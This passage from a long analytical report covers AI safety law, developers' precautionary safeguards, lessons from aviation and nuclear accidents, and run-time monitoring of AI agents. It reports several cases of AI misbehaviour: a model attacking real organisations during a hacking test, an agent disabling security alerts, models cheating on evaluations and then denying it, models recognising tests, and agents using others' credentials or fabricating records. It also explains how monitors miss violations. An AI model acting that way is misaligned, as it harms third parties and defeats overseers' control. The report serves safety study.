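California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include loss of control over a model (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), but only when the loss of control causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's model that posted to GitHub injured nobody and described openly what it was doing, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

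A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much wider definition, which Stix and colleagues quote. It covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That would include the GitHub post, but it might also include thousands of trivial mistakes a day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban in later amendments. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but they can do little if the framework requires too little of the developer.

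| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Who decides | Compensating controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers | Use of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions | The provider, who writes them | Absent, since no safeguard buys wider use |
| EU AI Act, providers | Substantial modification | Repeat the assessment | The provider, with an outside assessor for some products | Required where design cannot remove a risk |
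| EU code | New tools, more compute or changed use | Reassess the risk and update the report | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Required if the risk is unacceptable |
| FDA change plan | A planned software change | Pass the tests in the plan | The FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each update | Tests required, others at the FDA's discretion |
| M-25-21 | Waiver of a minimum practice | Justify it in writing and review it yearly | The agency's chief AI officer | Optional |
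| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | A new model or a serious incident | Publish plans and report incidents | The developer | Optional, unless its own framework requires them |

### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

These laws leave so much to developers that the companies' own policies matter a great deal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with each ability needs. They are hard to apply when tests cannot show whether a model has reached the threshold for one of these abilities.

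In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold for them. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

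ASL-3 included classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. It also included tighter security against model theft, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability under its policy, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It therefore added safeguards, including training the agent to refuse dangerous requests, constant monitoring and action against the accounts of people who misused it.

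Both companies acted as if the risk were at the upper end of the plausible range, as a careful engineer would with an untested crane. They also set a sensible burden of proof. They only had to admit that they could not prove their models safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove danger before the Challenger launch.

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is much more effective when the company also closes the accounts of people who keep trying. If the classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the person opens another account.

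These safeguards also address only the hazards that the policies name. A filter for questions about weapons does not stop an agent from submitting a false tip to the police. It will also sometimes block questions from legitimate biologists.

### How the policies have changed

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's with the EU code's rule for deciding whether to proceed. Anthropic has since made the larger change by dropping, in February 2026, its commitment to pause training or release unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

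Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors continued. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the best-funded governments. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

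Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

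Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by one company might only let another take the lead. But the new policy replaces a stopping condition with a judgement made at the time. Managers must first decide whether their company is ahead, and they have a commercial reason to conclude that it is not.

Anthropic signed the EU code, so it is still committed to proceeding only if it judges the risk acceptable under criteria it sets itself, whatever its rivals do.

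Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

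In practice, OpenAI has also used precautionary ratings more widely. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. For models at the next level, "Critical", the policy requires safeguards during development as well as at release, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's halt to a major training run in August 2026 illustrated the need for these earlier safeguards.

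### A hospital uses approved AI on children

Suppose a hospital buys approved software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The label limits its use to adults, and its maker showed that it finds 95% of collapsed lungs in adults. The children's ward wants to use the software too, and nobody plans to alter it.

In Europe, medical device law already applies, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply alongside it from 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. From then on, the hospital would break its duty to follow the instructions. The manufacturer would have to include use on children in its risk estimate because such use is easy to foresee. If the hospital learned of a serious incident, it would have to tell the manufacturer immediately.

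The hospital would probably not become the provider under the AI Act, since the software was already high-risk and has not changed. If the hospital's technicians lowered the alarm threshold to suit children, the case that it had substantially modified the software would be much stronger. Medical device law also puts the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose. National law largely governs a doctor's occasional off-label use, but routine off-label use across a whole ward is harder to defend. The safer course is to ask the manufacturer to extend the approval or to run a formal clinical study.

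American law gives doctors more freedom. The FDA regulates the device, but Congress has barred it from interfering when a doctor uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for any condition. The doctor still owes the patient competent care and may face a malpractice claim. The manufacturer may not promote the software for children without the FDA's approval. If the software may have contributed to a death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer.

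If the hospital instead studies how well the software works on children, it may need approval from an ethics board and the parents' consent. Gathering evidence can therefore involve more paperwork than using the software without a study. A federal hospital, such as one that treats soldiers' families, has less freedom because M-25-21 would require testing before use unless the chief AI officer granted a waiver.

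The useful precautions depend on how the software could hurt a child. A radiologist reads every image eventually, so the main danger is delay. If flagged images wait ten minutes and others wait four hours, a child whose collapsed lung the software misses may wait too long. A rule that someone reads every child's X-ray within 30 minutes, whatever the software's result, would limit that delay, but having a second radiologist check the readings would not.

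The ward could also start by recording the software's results without letting them change the queue, much as British crews may switch on a device they are not allowed to rely on. If the software found all of the first 30 collapsed lungs, its true miss rate could still be about 10%, twice the rate in adults. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 cases without a miss. A ward that sees 20 cases a year would need three years, so pooling records from several hospitals would be faster.

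## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The children's ward has to choose its precautions before it knows how well the software works on children. The people in the nine cases below faced similar choices, and some added no precautions.

| Case | Limit passed | Evidence held | Control added | Did it fit the hazard? | Time limit | Stopping condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
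| Nimrod XV230 | Fuel near a hot duct, never properly examined | Long service and a faulty safety case | None for the duct | No control | None | None | 14 killed |
| Twin-engine airliners | 60 minutes from an airport | Shutdown rates, usually over 250,000 engine-hours | Engine monitoring, separate mechanics, extra fuel and fire protection | Mostly | Maximum diversion time, but no expiry date | A high shutdown rate leads to a review | Shutdown rate more than halved |
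| Spanair 5022 | Faulty probe heater | A list entry written for a different fault | Heater switched off | No | 10 days | Icing on the route | 154 killed |
| Alaska 261 | Earlier maintenance intervals | Records of five aircraft for one extension, little for the rest | None | No control | None | Wear above 0.040 inch | 88 killed |
| Davis-Besse | Inspection deadline | Incomplete inspections | Cooler water, backups kept available, an assigned operator | Barely | 47 days | Leakage above 1 gallon a minute | Hole in the reactor head, no accident |
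| Challenger | Coldest earlier launch | 23 inspected flights and a few cold tests | None | No control | None | Launch constraint, repeatedly waived | 7 killed |
| Tesla Autopilot | Roads it was designed for | Known weakness with crossing traffic | Driver attention and warnings | Partly | None | Temporary lockout after ignored warnings | Fatal crashes and a recall |
| Waymo | Closed freeway lanes | A good average in ordinary driving | Software updates and restricted freeway service | Partly | None | None set in advance | No reported injuries, a state ban |
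| OpenAI's long-running model | Length of its safety tests | Shorter tests | Internal use only, later trajectory-level monitoring | Partly | None | None at first | Results posted publicly, access paused |

### Five conditions for an adequate control

The table suggests that a control should meet five conditions. It should address the actual hazard, survive whatever causes the original failure, work when someone checks it in place, have a time limit, and have a stopping condition. Each has exceptions among the nine cases.

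Controls aimed at the wrong hazard did little. Cooler water could not stop acid from corroding the reactor head at Davis-Besse, and switching off a heater at Madrid did not restore the take-off warning. Even a control aimed at the right hazard may not be enough. Waymo's June update was meant for construction zones, but its cars still entered closed lanes 11 times that autumn.

The larger difficulty is that operators cannot match a control to a hazard they have not noticed. The NRC and Spanair's mechanics each chose precautions for the danger they knew about. The precaution that helped at Davis-Besse was the early shutdown with a full inspection, although it was meant to address the cracks. An operator who is unsure of the hazard should therefore include at least one control that works for many kinds of fault, such as stopping early, inspecting the whole system or keeping people away from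 it.

A shared cause made the backup fail on Challenger, where both rubber rings were cold, and weakened it in Teslas, where drivers paid less attention because the software usually coped. Twin-engine airliners count against a strict version of this condition, because their two engines share a design, fuel and weather, yet the programme has a good record. Airlines removed some of the shared causes, and the rest turned out to be rare. How rare they must be depends on the risk from independent failures. In the earlier illustration, a shared cause behind only one shutdown in a thousand accounted for most of the danger.

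Checking the controls in place at Davis-Besse would have exposed two weak ones: the "dedicated" operator who had other duties and the sump that debris could block. Checking was not enough at Alaska Airlines, where mechanics measured the jackscrew five more times after a borderline reading and got a result within the limit. Those measurements showed the nut's condition that day, but not whether it would last another 9,550 flight hours. OpenAI also checked its new safeguards, but on incidents it had already seen.

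The time limit is the weakest of the five because it offers little protection against a failure that can happen on the first day. Flight 5022 crashed about half an hour into a ten-day allowance, while twin-engine airliners have crossed oceans for four decades under permission that has no expiry date. A deadline helps most when damage builds up slowly, as it did in the Alaska Airlines jackscrew and the Davis-Besse reactor head, or when an operator has promised to find missing evidence.

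Three of the most serious cases happened despite a stopping condition. The manager who imposed Challenger's launch constraint also waived it six times. Alaska Airlines had a firm wear limit but measured wear too rarely to catch it in time. At Davis-Besse, the limit on unidentified leakage was 40 times FirstEnergy's later estimate of the leak beside the cavity. A useful stopping condition needs a measurement that changes well before harm occurs and is taken often enough to catch the change. Someone other than the person who wants to continue should have the power to waive the condition.

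The FAA's rule for twin-engine airliners is less strict than that, because a high shutdown rate leads to an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal. It seems to work because a large fleet constantly produces new data.

Of the nine operations, only the twin-engine programme comes close to meeting all five conditions, and it is also the only clear success. That is encouraging, but it is only one case. The ratings in the table were also made with hindsight. In December 2001, NRC staff would probably have said that FirstEnergy's precautions fitted the hazard.

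### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Five of the nine cases ended in deaths, but this doesn't show that more than half of such operations do. Investigators write long reports about crashes, while usually nobody writes about an airliner that lands safely with a deferred repair or a ferry pilot who delivers an overweight aircraft.

This selection also makes it hard to tell how much controls help. Suppose 90% of all operations beyond a limit had weak controls, and controls made no difference to safety. About 90% of the accidents would still involve weak controls, and a reader of the accident reports would probably blame the weak controls. To check, someone would have to count the uneventful operations as well. Leaving the undamaged flights out of the Challenger discussion was a similar mistake.

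Accident reports are much better evidence of how a control can fail than of how often it does. One crash is enough to show that a precaution for one fault can leave another unaddressed, but not whether this happens once in a hundred deferred repairs or once in a million.

AI companies choose most of the incidents they publish, so their accounts also have selection bias. But a laboratory that tests a model records every run, including those without incidents, and can calculate how often incidents occur. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

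The rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. It does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Still, no one could calculate even this limited a rate for deferred repairs from accident reports alone.

### Run-time assurance and other limits outside the model

When engineers cannot prove a component safe, they often surround it with components they can prove safe. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks a complex component while it operates and hands control to a trusted fallback if the system approaches a limit. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) recommends this for AI that controls physical equipment. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in an AI system, and that engineers can often avoid this problem by not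 relying on the AI for safety.

Suppose a chemical plant adds an AI controller to its existing one. In each control cycle, a monitor reads the temperature and pressure and decides which of the two will control the plant next. The plant's engineers then have to show three things:

- The monitor notices trouble early enough to hand over control.
- The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
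- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

If the plant also has a separate emergency shutdown system, a badly behaved AI mostly causes unnecessary shutdowns. These cost money, but the engineers have a much easier task than proving the AI safe.

For an AI agent, the first requirement is easy to meet when the limit is simple. Ordinary software can enforce a spending cap or block internet access, however persuasive or confused the agent is. It is much harder to judge whether an email reveals something told in confidence, and the monitor for that is usually another language model.

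The second requirement is often easier for an agent to meet than for a machine, because a coding agent can stop, while an airliner over the ocean or a burning solid rocket cannot. Pausing also disrupts the work fairly little. After its July incident, UK AISI halted its highest-risk hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The institute resumed most of the work by October, about two months after it reported the incident.

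Pausing an AI agent does not always prevent harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them unusable, so the hospital needs a way to restore the old copy. Pausing also cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

Agents have already broken the third requirement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. It seems to have misread the instruction rather than tried to escape supervision, but the alerts were still disabled. The company should not give the agent permission to change the monitor's settings.

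In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) try to define an operating envelope for these agents. It has five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how far it may act without approval. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a payment and file a report but may not approve a loan.

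Such an envelope is only as good as the tests behind it. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios automatically from a structured description of each industry and its rules. In their pilot, the scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, leaving more than half untested. A common method based on invented users covered 33.1%.

They also describe a bank's screening agent that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The mistake did no harm because the agent was running in shadow mode, meaning the bank did not act on its results. The agent had not exceeded any limit that a person would think to measure, such as the number of customers or the size of a payment.

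### Why airliner rules do not transfer directly

A diversion limit works because flying time is a good measure of the danger. If a crew must fly twice as long on one engine, that engine is about twice as likely to fail. Running time is a poorer measure of the danger from an AI agent. An agent that summarises reports for eight hours may be safer than one that spends ten minutes on an impossible task with a password it could use. A developer could count steps, failed attempts or tools instead, but nobody has shown that any of these predicts harm as well as flying time does.

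Defining the envelope also poses a more basic difficulty. The National Academies point out that engineers specify a learned component by its training examples, and no set of examples can include every situation. They conclude that some assumptions about such a component, especially about how it will recognise unfamiliar situations, cannot be checked before it enters service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, raises the similar concern that it is hard to list the ways an AI system could go wrong without a clear statement of what it should do.

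AI models also change too quickly to build up a long service record. Airlines may fly an approved aircraft and engine for decades. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had published safety results for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Tuan and Sanyal tie each certificate to one version of an agent, which is sensible but means repeating the certification often.

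Adelard disagrees with Winther and Fredriksen about AI that keeps learning while it works. Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change would be safe. Winther and Fredriksen would allow such learning because their monitor and fallback do not depend on how the AI works. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the evidence needed depends on the fallback. Operators can use an AI that changes every day in a chemical plant with a proven old controller, but if an agent's only fallback is another AI, they need evidence about the AI itself.

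Developers can gather that evidence faster for software because they can run many copies at once. A fleet of 350 agents would accumulate 250,000 hours, the FAA's usual minimum for a new engine, in about a month. But these hours are less informative than engine hours because copies of a model are identical, whereas engines of the same type wear differently and are maintained by different mechanics. If an unusual phrase in a web page misleads one copy, it may well mislead all of them on the same day.

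Using a different company's model as the monitor should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because models can share a bad habit. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated on some tasks, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. This does not prove that one model would overlook another's cheating, but a developer should measure how often the monitor and the agent fail together before treating them as independent.

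### Researchers for and against the comparison

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) favour borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they take four questions from those fields: does a system behave the same way each time, cope with small disturbances, predict when it is likely to fail, and do limited damage when it does?

Their measure of consistency shows why a success rate is not enough. They run each task several times, calculate the share *p* of successful runs, and score the agent's consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect.

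Researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. Waymo's average crash rate could hide rare disasters in the same way.

Many critics doubt comparisons between AI and nuclear technology in particular. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The critics' main objections are that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop much of it, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the risks. Many of these objections concern treaties and weapons, and they apply less to borrowing a method for testing a backup pump.

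Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because we learn something by finding out why a rule would not work. The engine shutdown rate, for example, has no direct equivalent for agents, and looking for one shows that we lack an agreed definition of a serious failure and a sensible unit of use.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike an engine on a test stand, may recognize that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at detecting made-up data, inconsistent replies from their tools and obstacles that seem designed to test them. A test that looked realistic to older models may therefore look artificial to newer ones.

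A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. To check whether suspicion affected behavior, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the choices changed. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

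OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. This is the opposite of the concern that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

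The likely explanation is that some models misjudged the purpose of the test. Models that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Models that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use. A developer can therefore use such a test to help choose the safer of two models, but not to determine how often the chosen model will misbehave.

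A bad result is easy to dismiss when the model believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in which the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. This is the careful choice, because an attack on a real company does the same damage whether or not the model thinks the company is simulated.

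### From eight-hour runs to a 72-hour run

Suppose a developer has tested an agent in 1,000 runs of eight hours each and seen no severe event, such as the agent deleting a customer's data. The developer now wants to sell 72-hour runs. The tests contain 8,000 hours, so by the rule of thumb from the crane example, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

3 ÷ 8,000 = 0.000375 severe events per hour

Over 72 hours this comes to 0.027, so the tests cannot rule out a risk of up to about 2.7% per run, though the true risk may be far lower. At that rate, a customer who started 1,000 such runs might see about 27 severe events.

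This calculation assumes that the 70th hour is no more dangerous than the first, and none of the tests lasted long enough to check. Different assumptions give very different answers from the same 1,000 clean runs:

| How the hourly risk changes during a run | Upper bound for a 72-hour run |
|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of the time elapsed | 0.9% |
| Stays constant | 2.7% |
| Rises in proportion to the time elapsed | 22% |
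| Changes in an unknown way after eight hours | No useful bound |

The last row describes what the developer knows. Given OpenAI's experience with its long-running model, a change of behaviour late in a run is a realistic worry.

The developer could have avoided the assumption by using the same 8,000 hours for 111 runs of 72 hours. If all of them had been clean, the upper bound would also have been 2.7%, and it would have held however the risk changed within a run. The developer would have learned more about the product it wants to sell, though less about short runs.

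Both calculations also assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 runs were 50 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent did the same thing each time, the developer would have only 50 independent results. The upper bound for an eight-hour run would be about 6% instead of 0.3%. And if the agent recognised most of the runs as tests, the bound might not apply to customers' work at all.

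### What a monitor that catches 90% would change

If the developer adds trajectory-level monitoring that stops 90% of severe events before they do harm, and the hourly risk is constant, the upper bound for a 72-hour run falls from 2.7% to 0.27%. That is slightly below the 0.3% for an eight-hour run without a monitor. By that comparison, the longer run with its compensating control offers an equivalent level of safety, provided the monitor stops at least eight in nine severe events, or 89%.

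This comparison favors the longer run because only that run has a monitor. If the developer put the same monitor on eight-hour runs, their upper bound would fall to 0.03%, and the bound for the 72-hour run would again be nine times as high. The monitored estimate also still assumes that the hourly risk is constant. If that risk rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the upper bound for the 72-hour run is about 2.4% even with a 90% monitor.

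The developer cannot learn the monitor's catch rate from ordinary use, because severe events are rare and the ones it misses may never be discovered. Someone has to plant violations in realistic runs and count how many the monitor stops. If it stops 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 80%, which would mean twice the remaining risk that the estimate implies. For the developer to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 90%, the monitor would need to stop 29 of 29 planted violations, or 45 of 46.

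The choice of planted violations matters as much as their number. If the agent openly describes nine-tenths of them in its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning could score 90% while missing every violation the agent doesn't describe. In AISI's tests, some models wrote almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated. Asking them afterwards did not help much, since they admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

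A fair test would therefore include violations that the agent does not mention and kinds that the monitor's designers have never seen. OpenAI has a promising way to find them, using other AI agents with a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last. They have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. People who did not build the monitor should choose which of these cases go into its test.

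Many of the violations should come late in a 72-hour run, when the monitor has a long record to read. A catch should count only if the session stops before the harm is done. An alert after an agent has deleted the data helps investigators but does not reduce the 2.7%. The developer should also measure false alarms during the same test, because people will soon switch off a monitor that interrupts every other run.

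Finally, the catch rate applies only to the agent and monitor tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening in new models, some faster than UK AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and their limits are poorly understood. A developer who replaces the agent with a newer model has to measure the catch rate again before relying on it for a 72-hour run.
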